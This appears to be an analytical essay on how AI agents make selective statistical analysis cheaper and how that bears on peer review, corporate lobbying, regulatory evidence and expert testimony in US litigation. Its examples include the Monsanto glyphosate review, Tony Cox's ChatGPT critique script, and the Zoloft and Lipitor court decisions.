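Most social scientists were not using coding agents regularly by early 2026. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative researchers in February and March. Of these, 81% had used AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. That share was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 6% in public health. Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used agents regularly, more than twice the share of tenured professors.

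Survey respondents who used coding agents had posted about 75% more working papers in the previous six months than others in the same discipline and at the same career stage, but they had not submitted more papers to journals. The survey can't establish that agents caused the difference, because early adopters may already have been more productive.

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, the most popular agent in the survey, recruited the respondents for a study that offered them access to the company's paid accounts. They were therefore probably keener on AI than their colleagues, and the true adoption rate at the time may have been below 20%. The survey also included few health researchers, so it provides little evidence about the people who write NHANES papers.

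### Why peer review lets these papers through

Dahl (2026), who manages the submission system ScholarOne, reports in *Is Growth Always Good News* that journals using it received 33% more manuscripts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Growth the year before was 17%. These totals include both good and bad papers, and they don't show how many authors used AI.

Bruno (2026) complains in *Could AI Help Fix Peer Review* that the supply of reviewers has not kept up with submissions. Cunningham shows the consequence using an identity in which the number of manuscripts under review equals monthly submissions multiplied by the months each manuscript takes. A journal that receives 100 a month and spends three months on each has 300 under review. If submissions rise by a third, it will have 400, unless it finds more reviewers or gives each manuscript less time.

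Reviewers see only the final analysis, as in the experiment by Miao and colleagues, so giving them more time would not solve the main problem. A reviewer of the paper on vitamin D and depression could confirm the p-value of 0.032 without learning about the 27 other papers on depression.

Peer review was a weak filter for p-hacking before AI agents existed. *Unpacking p-Hacking and Publication Bias* (Brodeur, Carrell and colleagues, 2023) analysed submissions to an economics journal and found that results were already bunched just past the threshold for statistical significance when manuscripts arrived. Editors were more likely to reject marginally significant papers before review, but reviewers favoured significant results. Together, editors and reviewers had little effect on the bunching.

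Reviewers often ask for a few robustness checks, meaning alternative analyses that should give a similar answer. These checks offer some protection against p-hacking when each new analysis takes an author hours of work. dyb's *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap* summarises a model by Nic Fishman and Gabriel Sekeres in which authors search through correlated analyses and disclose only some of them. When searching takes little effort, an author can keep going until a favourable analysis also passes the usual checks.

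AI also removes some of the surface flaws that helped editors to spot weak work. Anna Wexler, who edits a bioethics journal, told Marketplace's *Academic journals are flooded with AI submissions* (2026) that AI gives articles a "sheen" that makes them sound better argued than they are. Pepinsky could still recognise at least half a dozen AI-written papers at the *Journal of East Asian Studies* by their errors of interpretation and characteristic style. Such papers would be harder to spot if the editor knew the subject less well or the author edited the draft more carefully.

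Some peer reviewers now have AI write their reviews. The best figures come from machine-learning conferences, which review papers much as journals do. Journal Metrics' *AI-Written Peer Reviews* reports that the detection company Pangram Labs classified 21% of 75,800 reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference as fully AI-generated. Organisers of another conference, ICML, hid watermarks in manuscripts and caught 506 reviewers breaking its rules on AI. Detection software makes mistakes, and the rates at medical journals may differ.

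An AI reviewer that reads only the manuscript has the same limitation as a human one. Software could be more useful for comparing submissions with published papers. Maupin and colleagues found their 411 papers by matching words in titles and then reading the titles and abstracts, so a journal could catch many duplicates with a quick search before peer review. Such a search would not catch a p-hacked result on a new pair of variables.

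### Papers that few people read

Most of these papers may do little harm. Scientists have always published minor findings that their colleagues ignore, and few doctors are likely to change a treatment because of one more correlation in a survey. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (2026) suggests that the change may be easier to tolerate in fields such as machine learning, where researchers expect small advances and often reuse public data. Suchak and colleagues acknowledge that many of the NHANES associations survived correction and were of scientific interest.

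Yet some of the papers do attract attention. The 341 NHANES papers appeared in journals with an average impact factor of 3.6, which means that a typical recent article there receives a few citations a year. Maupin and colleagues give an example in which weaker research was cited more often. Three NHANES papers reported that people with low vitamin D were more likely to be depressed. A more thorough analysis of the survey found that the association disappeared after adjusting for diet quality and whether people could afford enough food. The three papers had 30 citations between them, compared with two for the more thorough analysis. This single comparison, which does not account for when each paper appeared, shows that some formulaic papers are read, but not how often they mislead anyone.

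Mass-produced papers do much of their harm even if hardly anyone reads them. An author who needs a publication for a promotion benefits as soon as the journal accepts the paper, and may take a post that a more careful researcher would have won. By then, editors and reviewers have spent hours on the manuscript. A systematic review may also include the result years later.

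## Lobbying and regulation

A company that wants to weaken a rule needs evidence that officials will use, unlike an academic seeking promotion, who can benefit from a formulaic paper that nobody reads. The best-documented examples of companies shaping such evidence predate language models, but AI now makes much of the same work cheaper, including criticising unwelcome studies.

### How commissioned evidence reaches a regulator

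Suppose an agency plans to limit workers' exposure to a solvent, and the manufacturer wants a weaker limit. The company commissions a study, which finds no harm at current exposure levels. A consultant combines the study with other research in a report on the solvent's risks. When the agency invites comments on a draft rule, the company attaches the report to its response. If the agency is persuaded, it may set a weaker limit in the final rule and cite the report as a reason.

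Real campaigns follow similar plans. In 2024 the US government set drinking-water limits for PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals, and industry groups challenged the limits in court. Perkins (2024) reported in the *Guardian* that Michael Dourson, a toxicologist who receives some funding from chemical makers, then emailed scientists, consultants and lawyers a plan to publish peer-reviewed research that companies could use against the limits. In Europe, according to Salvidge and Hosea (2025), makers of PFAS plastics have relied on industry-funded research and exaggerated claims in their campaign against restrictions.

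Each step used to require skilled work, and AI reduces the cost of some of it.

| Step | Main cost before AI | What AI makes cheaper | What remains costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Analysts' time and new experiments | Searching specifications, labelling records, drafting | Recruiting people, testing animals, measuring exposure |
| Consultant's report | Experts' time to read and summarise research | Reading, summarising, drafting | A respected expert willing to sign it |
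| Consultation response | Scientists and lawyers working to a deadline | Criticising the agency's evidence, adapting one response for several agencies | Evidence that withstands the agency's checks |
| Citation in a rule | Meetings with officials and follow-up analyses | Preparing briefings and answering technical questions | Officials' agreement, and a rule that survives in court |

AI reduces the cost of a study more when the data already exist. An AI agent can search public survey data for a few dollars, but a laboratory that tests a solvent on rats still has to obtain the animals and take the time to run the experiment. Campaign groups and regulators can use the same tools as manufacturers, so cheaper analysis does not automatically favour industry. AI can also mass-produce public comments on a draft rule, which increases the number of responses without adding evidence.

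### Ghostwriting before AI

The American drug company Wyeth paid a medical communications firm to produce articles about its hormone replacement drugs, and leading doctors agreed to have the articles published under their names. According to *We risk a deluge of AI-written ‘science’ pushing corporate interests* (Comerford, 2025), the practice came to light when thousands of women who had developed breast cancer after taking the drugs sued the company. Court filings revealed dozens of ghostwritten reviews and commentaries that promoted unproven benefits and played down harms. Wyeth insisted that the articles were accurate and that paying ghostwriters was common in the industry. Pfizer, which took over Wyeth in 2009, paid more than $1 billion in damages over the drugs.

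Monsanto, the maker of the weedkiller Roundup, wrote much of a safety review published under the names of three outside scientists, Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. The review appeared in *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* in April 2000 and concluded that Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate, posed no health risk to humans. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025) quotes a company email from the following month, which credited seven Monsanto employees with three years of work that included writing and "relationship building" with the authors. Monsanto planned to use the review to defend Roundup around the world and to set it apart from generic rivals.

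Internal Monsanto emails became public in 2017 during a lawsuit over glyphosate and cancer. In one from 2015, a company scientist suggested saving money on a new paper by writing it in-house and having outside scientists "edit & sign their names". He recalled that Monsanto had handled a 2000 review the same way.

Even so, the journal did not retract the review until November 2025. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that two researchers, Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, had requested it that July. They had found that the review was among the most cited 0.1% of articles on glyphosate and that researchers and policy documents still cited it without criticism after 2017. The journal's co-editor, Martin van den Berg, said theirs was the first complaint to reach him.

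Van den Berg's main reasons for the retraction were that Monsanto employees had apparently helped to write the article without credit as authors, and that its conclusions on cancer relied entirely on unpublished Monsanto studies although other research existed. According to the nutrition researcher Marion Nestle (2026), the notice also said that Monsanto may have made undisclosed payments to the authors.

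The retraction does not establish that glyphosate causes cancer. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, says that the article's acknowledgements adequately described the company's role and that regulators worldwide have independently found glyphosate safe. *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro* (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the journal should reverse its decision.

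The review's effect on regulation is also disputed. The New Lede reports that regulators around the world, including the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), cited it as evidence of safety. An EPA spokesman replied that the agency had never relied on the article for its conclusions and had reviewed more than 6,000 studies. Both statements may be true, since an agency can cite a paper without relying on it.

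Both companies influenced readers by hiding who had written the articles and, in Monsanto's case, by basing the conclusions on the company's own studies. Neither is known to have p-hacked the articles. A language model could have done much of the drafting that Monsanto's staff did, but the review would still have needed the three outside names to look independent.

### Whether cheap studies will increase corporate influence

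Comerford, a behavioural scientist at the University of Stirling, uses the word "resmearch" for studies made to persuade, without concern for truth. He argues that AI has cut the cost of producing them almost to zero, because one person can now write several plausible papers in hours, whereas a single paper used to take months. This makes resmearch more tempting for businesses. Under new British guidance, baby-food producers should suggest health benefits only where scientific evidence supports them. Comerford expects this to increase demand for favourable studies.

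His claim about cost is largely right for papers based on public data, but a company that needs a new clinical trial or animal experiment will save much less. A paper produced in hours may also contain errors, which someone must spend time finding before a regulator or an opponent does.

Comerford cites the surge in formulaic health papers as evidence that such papers are already spreading. As the previous section explained, that surge began before ChatGPT's release, and academic career incentives could explain much of it. Comerford acknowledges that corporate interests may not have motivated these papers. He gives no example of a company that has used AI to produce a favourable study.

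The argument also assumes that cost was holding companies back, which is doubtful for the largest ones. Monsanto could afford to have staff work on the glyphosate review for three years, and a few thousand dollars for a human analyst's search would be trivial compared with the sales at stake. Cheap analysis probably matters more to small firms, local campaigns and trade groups, and in disputes over minor rules that would never have justified hiring a consultant. Comerford's baby-food example fits this pattern, since a small producer might want evidence for a single claim on a label.

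Comerford notes that research can influence policy without passing peer review. For example, when Justice Samuel Alito of the US Supreme Court wrote about the right to carry guns, he cited an academic's briefing paper based on a survey about gun use. A group that the *New York Times* describes as pro-gun had funded the survey and its author. The survey data are not public, so outsiders can't check whether the results are sound.

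Regulators can discount results they expect an interested party to have selected, but only if they know who was behind the study, and Wyeth and Monsanto concealed their involvement.

### An AI tool for criticising studies

An interested party can also gain by weakening the evidence against it. The clearest documented use of AI in this area is a tool that Tony Cox, a risk analyst in Denver, developed to criticise causal claims in epidemiology. The American Chemistry Council, which represents US chemical makers, has funded the work.

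Cox (2023) explains how the tool works in *An AI assistant to help review and improve causal reasoning*. The user divides a paper into six sections, such as the study design and the discussion. A script then sends ChatGPT prewritten questions about each section in a fixed order. ChatGPT fills in tables that list, for example, the assumptions behind a study's design and whether the authors tested them. The script pastes these tables into later questions. The abstract comes last, so that ChatGPT assesses the main claims in light of the problems it has already listed.

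Cox demonstrated the tool on Wu and colleagues' study of fine particles in the air, known as PM2.5. Using data on 68.5 million older Americans, Wu and colleagues found that reducing long-term exposure by 10 micrograms per cubic metre lowered the risk of death by 6% to 7%. They estimated that tightening the US standard from 12 micrograms to 10 would save about 143,000 lives in a decade.

Before using the script, Cox asked ChatGPT whether the study's causal conclusions were valid, and it answered that the evidence was strong. After the script, it described the study's claims as overly optimistic and advised proposing "a more measured policy recommendation". Some of this change may reflect closer reading, since at least one of the favourable assessments used only the abstract. But the script also encouraged ChatGPT to be critical. Its question about the discussion section included a warning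 that the text "may contain unwarranted or inadequately supported claims", and its question about the abstract requested a sceptical assessment. Balani and Panda's experiment showed that prompting a model for harsh criticism can lead it to dispute even a clear effect.

Cox considered most of the tool's points sound but thought its reviews were too lenient overall. For instance, they did not clearly criticise the study's models for ignoring interactions between pollution and temperature. He rejected one criticism, that the authors had run many statistical models without correcting for multiple comparisons. The tool had treated this as a sign of p-hacking, but the authors had run the models to check whether the result was robust, which is a safeguard against p-hacking. Cox did not formally evaluate the quality of the reviews.

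Many of the tool's other criticisms concern real limitations of observational research, but it is harder to judge how much those limitations matter. Wu and colleagues suggested that errors in estimating people's exposure would make the effect look smaller than it is, while Cox argued that they could also make it look larger. The tool's summary listed inaccurate exposure estimates as a possible problem but didn't give the likely direction or size of the errors. A regulator who reads a long list of such possibilities may lose confidence in a result even if none of them would change it much.

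The Council is interested in regulation as well as in helping authors improve their drafts. Cox's summary of its project, *Artificial Intelligence Technologies to Develop a “Causal Research Assistant”*, describes the aim as improving causal analyses for use in "product stewardship and regulatory decision making". The project runs from September 2023 to June 2026. A trial with authors and reviewers at the journal *Global Epidemiology* ended early because too few people took part. The project then expanded to reviews of whole groups of papers, which it aimed to automate fully if possible. In April 2025 it expanded again, to test whether observational studies relevant to regulation met standards for reporting and causal inference.

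*Inside A Plan To Use AI To Amplify Doubts* (Noor, 2025), a *Guardian* report, draws on emails in which Cox told industry researchers that he wanted to remove "propaganda" from epidemiology and perform "critical thinking at scale". Cox had previously questioned evidence of chemical harms on behalf of the cigarette maker Philip Morris USA and the American Petroleum Institute, and had let the Institute copy-edit his findings. He replied that the edit was one small suggested change, and that he had also received public research funding.

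Critics fear the tool will automate an old industry tactic of casting doubt on evidence of harm. In Environmental Health News' *New AI tool raises concerns over industry's ability to sow doubt*, Chris Frey, an associate dean of engineering at North Carolina State University, said that science denial often sounds convincing because it contains valid points, but that it exaggerates some and leaves out others.

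Cox declared the Council's funding in his paper and wrote that the conclusions were solely his own. He argues that the script makes reviews more transparent because anyone can read its questions. Since he prepares the questions before choosing a paper, people can debate the principles of a good review without knowing whose research will suffer. This is an advantage over a hired expert who can invent new standards for each unwelcome study. But preparing the questions in advance does not make them neutral. Cox based them on an article criticising a 2022 EPA risk assessment, and someone can still choose which papers to run through the script.

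### Selective criticism

Suppose a chemical raises the risk of a disease by 10%. Ten equally good studies estimate the increase at 0, 2, 5, 8, 9, 11, 12, 15, 18 and 20%, so their average is correct. A manufacturer that ran all ten could report selectively by publishing only the five lowest estimates, which average 4.8%.

If independent researchers have already published all ten studies, the manufacturer can't hide any, but it can have an AI tool criticise the five with the highest estimates and submit the reviews to the regulator. If the regulator then disregards those five, the average of the rest is again 4.8%. If it only halves their weight, the average falls to 8.3%. A campaign group could instead discredit the five lowest estimates, which would raise the average to 15.2%.

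Every criticism in this example could be correct, because almost any observational study has unmeasured differences between groups or errors in its data. The criticisms still mislead the regulator because nobody has examined the other five studies as closely. Selective reporting misleads in a similar way, since each published result can be accurate while the set is biased.

Cox's original script could produce this imbalance without anyone intending it. It first looks for claims that an exposure harms health or that reducing it would help, and the review may end if it finds none. A study that reports no link between a chemical and a disease could therefore escape criticism, even if it was too small to detect one. The newer version compares several papers at once, which should help, although the user still decides which papers to include. Cox (2025), in *An AI assistant for critically assessing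 and synthesizing clusters of journal articles*, tried it on four papers about formaldehyde and leukaemia whose conclusions partly conflicted.

Before AI, a detailed critique of one epidemiological study could take an expert days, which limited how many studies a company could attack. A script can now use an AI model to review dozens of papers for little more than the cost of running the model. Replying to the critiques may take longer than producing them, especially if the original researchers have to run new analyses to show that a suggested bias is small. US agencies must respond to significant comments on their proposed rules, so a large volume of technically plausible criticism could delay a rule even if it persuaded no one.

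Selective criticism is easier to correct than selective reporting in one respect. A regulator can't include results that a company never published, but the studies that escaped criticism are public. An agency could run the same script on all ten studies and see whether those with low estimates did any better.

### AI in disputes over climate policy

In March 2025 a paper claiming that humans are not responsible for global warming listed Grok 3, a language model from xAI, as its lead author. Science Feedback's *What is peer-review?* reports that Grok generated most of the content and that the human co-authors edited it. *Science of Climate Change*, a journal published by a Norwegian group that opposes mainstream climate science, accepted the paper 12 days after submission. Reputable journals don't allow AI authors, because a model can't take responsibility for the work.

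According to AFP (2025), supporters presented the paper on social media as the first peer-reviewed climate research led by AI, and experts warned against treating such work as neutral. Wyeth had used the names of respected doctors to make its articles look independent, and here the model's supposed objectivity served the same purpose. But the experiments on steering show that an AI analyst's conclusions can depend heavily on what its user asks for. One blog post sharing the paper drew more than a million views, but the paper is not known to have influenced any rule.

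AI played a small part in a report that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited in a rulemaking. In 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, chose five researchers who dispute mainstream climate science to write the report for his department. The EPA was preparing to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger health, which is the legal basis for major US climate rules. The proposed repeal referred to the report 28 times, according to E&E News' *DOE climate report could create problems for EPA*.

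Emails that later emerged in a lawsuit show that the group asked an AI tool to check its draft for accuracy and bias. According to DeSmog's *Trump EPA abandons climate working group report in endangerment finding repeal* (2026), the tool flagged a misinterpreted projection, "cherry-picked references" to two members' own studies and the omission of contrary research. One member called the review "far better than what we would get from ‘real’ scientists", but the group appears to have mainly softened the draft's tone in response. AI reviewers can therefore detect selective citation, but a private review does little good if the authors can ignore it.

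The department's human reviewers had two business days to assess the report. One wrote that reviewing the topics properly would take more time, according to *DOE sees bigger role for climate contrarians, records show* (Waldman, 2026). An official had asked the group to keep the page numbers from its May draft because the EPA planned to cite them, which suggests that parts of the text were settled before the review. Ross McKitrick, a member of the group, told DeSmog that the group had fully responded to the department's reviewers.

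After the report was published, 85 scientists and other experts submitted a 435-page critique. The EPA still completed the repeal in February 2026. It based the decision on legal arguments and said it was not relying on the report, partly because of concerns that commenters had raised.

AI may have a larger role in the next National Climate Assessment, a report that Congress requires every four years. E&E News reported that Ryan Maue, a former chief scientist of the US weather and oceans agency, wrote in late 2025 that he was working on the assessment with help from Grok and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The choice of studies and of instructions to the AI could bias such a report, but using AI to draft it is not evidence of selective analysis.

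None of these cases proves that a lobby has used AI to search through specifications for a favourable result, but such a search would be hard to discover. The public learned about ghostwriting at Wyeth and Monsanto, and about the climate group's AI review, because lawsuits forced the release of internal documents. Cox's emails came from freedom of information requests, which cover public bodies but not a company's own files. If a company ran an AI analyst privately, the rejected specifications would exist only in its logs, and it could delete them before anyone asked for them.

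## Litigation

Courts have a better chance than journals or regulators of discovering a selective analysis, because each side in a lawsuit can question the other's experts under oath. But American procedure lets each side keep much of its preparatory work secret, and AI makes it possible to do a great deal of that work at little expense.

### How judges screen experts

A woman who develops diabetes while taking a drug and sues the manufacturer must prove that the drug can cause diabetes and that it caused hers. Both sides hire experts, such as a statistician to reanalyse trial data or an epidemiologist to review published studies. Each expert who will testify usually writes a report and answers the other side's questions in a deposition, a sworn interview before the trial. Either side can then ask the judge to exclude the other's expert.

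Federal judges decide these requests under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. The expert must have sufficient data and apply reliable methods reliably. A judge may ask whether anyone has tested or peer-reviewed the method, how often it goes wrong and whether other scientists accept it. Judges are supposed to assess the method, not the conclusion, and to leave weak but admissible evidence to be challenged in cross-examination.

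A 2023 amendment spelled out that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets these requirements. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) explains that many courts had let juries weigh defects that should have kept the testimony out.

Excluding expert testimony usually hurts plaintiffs more, because they have to prove causation. A plaintiff who loses her only expert on causation will normally lose the case without a trial, while a manufacturer that loses its expert can still argue that she has not proved her claim. For the same reason, a plaintiff would search for an analysis that finds an effect, while a manufacturer would need only one that doesn't.

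Courts in England and Wales rely less on excluding experts and more on controlling who appoints them. Under Part 35 of the Civil Procedure Rules, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the side that pays. Parties need the court's permission to use expert evidence, and the court can order them to share one expert. A shared expert has less reason to look for a result that suits either side, although each side can still pay for private advice.

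### Zoloft and birth defects

Judge Roth (2017) wrote the Third Circuit appeals court's decision in *In re Zoloft*, which covered 315 claims against Pfizer. The plaintiffs said that its antidepressant Zoloft causes heart defects in babies whose mothers take it early in pregnancy. The trial judge had excluded testimony from an epidemiologist who drew conclusions from trends across selected studies, many of them not statistically significant. The plaintiffs then turned to Nicholas Jewell, a statistician.

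Most of the studies reported an odds ratio, which is above 1 if heart defects were more common among babies exposed to the drug. The result is not significant if the confidence interval includes 1. Jewell argued that several non-significant results above 1 could together support a causal link. This can be sound reasoning, because if a drug is harmless, six independent studies will all come out above 1 only about 1.6% of the time. But the calculation fails if someone picked those six from a larger set because of their results. Among 12 independent studies of a harmless drug, there is a 61% chance that at least six will come out above 1. Jewell described a method for combining such results but did not apply it to the Zoloft studies and instead discussed the trend in words.

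Roth found that Jewell also treated results in the Zoloft studies differently depending on their direction. Suppose one study gives an odds ratio of 0.8, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 1.28, and another gives 1.25, with an interval from 0.78 to 2. These results are mirror images, and neither is significant. An expert can dismiss the first as non-significant and point out that its interval extends above 1, then count the second as support without mentioning that its interval extends below 1. Both studies then seem to help the plaintiffs.

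His own calculations had similar problems. He pooled two studies that compared women who took Zoloft during pregnancy with women who had paused their medication. The two studies defined a pause differently, and he didn't explain why he left out a third study with a similar design. He also reanalysed a study that had found no significant effect, to allow for the possibility that depression itself raises the risk. The original analysis had already allowed for this, so Roth thought the reanalysis "seems conclusion-driven". He also didn't explain why a larger study from 2015, which included almost all the data from three of the earlier studies, found no significant association.

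The court upheld the expert's exclusion. It assumed that each of his techniques was reliable in general, but found that he had applied different ones to different groups of studies without saying why. It declined to require statistical significance, because a small study can miss a real effect and a biased study can produce a significant result when there is none. It also rejected some of the trial judge's criticisms, explaining, for example, that an expert may reach a different conclusion from the one a study reports, or change an assumption to see whether a result holds. The decision therefore allows experts to try several analyses, provided they treat the evidence consistently and explain their choices.

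### Lipitor and diabetes

Jewell again worked for plaintiffs suing Pfizer in the Fourth Circuit's *In re Lipitor* (2018). More than 3,000 women claimed that Lipitor, Pfizer's cholesterol drug, had given them diabetes. Jewell had reanalysed two sets of data for them.

One set came from seven trials in the original application for the drug's approval. Jewell compared how many patients on Lipitor and on placebo had raised blood glucose. He began with Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, and got a p-value of 0.0654. His initial report left this out and gave a mid-p value of 0.04 instead. Fisher's test adds the probability of the observed result to those of more extreme ones. The mid-p method counts only half the probability of the observed result, so it always gives a smaller p-value from the same data.

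Some statisticians prefer the mid-p method because Fisher's test is overcautious in small samples, and the trial judge accepted that the method can be valid. The objection was that Jewell had used it only after Fisher's test gave a non-significant result, and then reported only the favourable result. The plaintiffs replied that he had run a variety of calculations, but the Fourth Circuit treated it as cherry-picking that he had included the tests that helped them and omitted one that didn't. Jewell had also counted patients with a single high glucose reading, although he had testified elsewhere in the litigation that one reading was not a reliable sign of diabetes.

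The other set came from ASCOT-LLA, a randomised trial sponsored by Pfizer. A committee that did not know which patients were taking Lipitor had diagnosed diabetes by criteria fixed in advance, and the trial found no significant difference in diabetes between the groups. Jewell thought the committee's definition risked missing cases, and substituted his own, which required at least two glucose readings above 125 mg/dL during treatment. This was only one of the committee's three criteria, yet he found more cases than the committee had, and a significantly higher risk with Lipitor among patients already prone to diabetes.

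The judges accepted that reanalysing a trial is sometimes appropriate. But Jewell was not a doctor, had chosen his definition with hindsight, and had identified the cases without blinding or access to patients' full medical records. They upheld the exclusion of his testimony on both sets of data.

His exclusion did not settle whether Lipitor causes diabetes. The trial judge allowed another of the plaintiffs' experts to testify that it can do so at the highest dose, 80 mg. The women still lost because none produced enough evidence that the drug had caused her own diabetes.

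The Fourth Circuit itself misread the p-value, writing that a value below 0.05 means there is less than a 5% chance that an association is a false positive. The American Statistical Association warns against this error. The mistake did not affect the court's objection to the missing test, since a judge does not need statistics to see that an expert has left out an unfavourable result. But it suggests that judges may struggle with subtler kinds of selection.

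### Searches that the other side cannot see

The judges in the Lipitor case knew that Jewell had run Fisher's test first. A party that wanted to hide such a test could get someone else to run it. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs what parties must disclose, treats testifying experts very differently from experts who only advise the lawyers.

| Material | Can the other side usually obtain it? |
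|---|---|
| The testifying expert's final report, fee, and the facts and data the expert considered | Yes |
| Assumptions supplied by the lawyers that the expert relied on | Yes |
| Drafts of the expert's report | No |
| Most other communications between the lawyers and a testifying expert who must write a report | No |
| The work of a consulting expert who won't testify | Only in exceptional circumstances |

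These protections have a good purpose. Before a 2010 amendment shielded drafts, lawyers and experts worked hard to avoid creating any, and some parties paid for a second set of experts whom they could talk to freely.

They also allow a law firm to hide a search for favourable results. The firm could ask a consultant to run 5,000 specifications with an AI agent, which would cost about $80 at the prices in the experiment by Miao and colleagues. If the mid-p method and a particular definition of diabetes gave the best results, the firm could look for an expert who already preferred both. The expert would not need to see the search, and could truthfully say in a deposition that they had run only one analysis.

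AI could also remove the flaws that led to Jewell's exclusion. Both courts objected to inconsistencies he had not adequately explained. An agent can look for a favourable result among specifications that treat every study alike, and can write a reasonable justification for each choice. The Lipitor trial judge said that the mid-p method by itself would not have made Jewell's analysis unreliable. If his report had used the method from the start and cited the statisticians who recommend it, the objection to it would have been much weaker. His new definition of diabetes would still have been vulnerable, because the clinical trial's investigators had fixed theirs in advance and he had to justify replacing it.

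Once the other side has the expert's report and data, it can have its own agent run the alternative analyses, even if it never finds out what its opponent ran. An agent with the Lipitor data could have tried both tests with several definitions of diabetes in minutes, and Pfizer's expert could have told the jury how often the result was significant. Before AI, a side with little money might not have been able to afford that work, so cheaper analysis may help the poorer side most.

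This safeguard works only if both sides have the data. Jewell could reanalyse the ASCOT trial because Pfizer had to hand over its records. A manufacturer can search its own data years before anyone sues, while a plaintiff must wait for the court to order disclosure. The opposing expert also works for an interested party, and might show the jury only the alternative analyses that make the first result look fragile.

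### Studies made for lawsuits

Peer review is one factor judges may consider under *Daubert*, which gives both sides a reason to get their evidence into journals. The American Tort Reform Association's *The Junk Science Playbook* (2026) collects examples from plaintiffs' lawyers. The association advocates for defendants and filed arguments supporting Pfizer in both the Zoloft and Lipitor appeals.

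The best-documented example in litigation involves the heartburn drug Zantac. In 2019 Valisure, a testing company in Connecticut, told the US Food and Drug Administration that the drug could form NDMA, a cancer-causing chemical, in the human body. A federal judge later found that Valisure had created the NDMA by heating the drug to 266°F (130°C). The company had also tested the drug with an amount of salt that would kill a person. Emails from the litigation showed that Valisure had coordinated its work with a plaintiffs' lawyer. Plaintiffs' lawyers paid a second laboratory, Emery Pharma, $2.2 million. According to the American Tort Reform Association, Emery found dangerous levels of NDMA only after the lawyers hired it. In 2022 the judge excluded evidence based on Emery's tests.

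Defendants have paid for research too. Georgia-Pacific, a building-products company, funded a series of studies to help it fight lawsuits over asbestos in a compound for sealing joints between wall panels. In 2013 a New York appeals court found that none of the articles disclosed that the company's lawyers had reviewed the manuscripts. Two falsely stated that Georgia-Pacific had played no part in the design, analysis or writing. The court ordered a judge to inspect the company's internal documents in private for evidence of fraud. The American Tort Reform Association attributes the lawsuits over the weedkiller glyphosate to junk science, although Monsanto, the defendant, had ghostwritten a review of glyphosate's safety.

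Funding alone does not make a study unreliable. Pfizer paid for the ASCOT trial, but the trial's blinded committee and fixed criteria made it more trustworthy than Jewell's reanalysis. The problem in the Zantac and asbestos cases was that readers did not know how closely lawyers had been involved.

Neither example involved AI or is known to have involved p-hacking, although choosing a temperature at which the wanted chemical forms resembles choosing a favourable specification. AI would do little to reduce the cost of the Zantac tests, which involved heating pills. It could be much more useful to a law firm that wanted a journal article that used public health data to link a product to a disease.

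### Experts who use AI

Courts have begun to deal with experts who rely on AI without saying so. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a dispute over a family trust, a New York judge learned that a financial expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to check his estimate of the losses. The expert could not remember what prompt he had used. The judge ran a similar calculation in Copilot on three court computers and got three slightly different answers. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, so that the court can decide whether it is admissible.

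In January 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota excluded a statement by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford misinformation researcher, because GPT-4o had introduced false citations while helping him draft it. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a multimillion-dollar lawsuit, reported in September 2026, in which an expert used ChatGPT to help create his report.

None of these cases is known to have involved p-hacking, and no court is known to have excluded an expert for using AI to search through analyses. A false citation is much easier to prove than a hidden search because anyone can check whether the cited article exists.

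### Proposed Rule 707

Federal judges may eventually have a rule specifically for AI evidence. The first draft of Rule 707, which Law360 printed, covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness. Such evidence would have to meet the standards of Rule 702 if that rule would apply to the same evidence presented by a witness. The draft exempted the output of basic scientific instruments. Steptoe's *AI in the Courtroom* gives the example of a defendant in a fraud trial who offers an AI-produced accounting report to rebut the government's theory.

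The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes for the federal courts, voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the rule for comment. The Justice Department dissented, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The public response was mixed. The American Bar Association called the rule redundant because existing rules cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supports business interests, objected that "machine-generated," taken literally, would cover any computer printout. Testimony for the committee's *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) included the objection that Rule 702 was worded for human experts and a call for the committee to define separate standards for machines. According to Furman, a few commenters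 thought any rule premature because there was no problem yet.

In support of the rule, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that prosecutors and others already use AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some critics feared that the rule would encourage this. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, answered that "the status quo already allows this", as quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*. The American College of Trial Lawyers also endorsed the rule, arguing that AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony.

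In May 2026 the committee redrafted proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707. The new version refers to artificial intelligence instead of machines, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system produced its output. The committee did not publish this version for comment, and planned to consult specialists in the autumn on whether any rule was necessary. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for more than three years. By late 2026 officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

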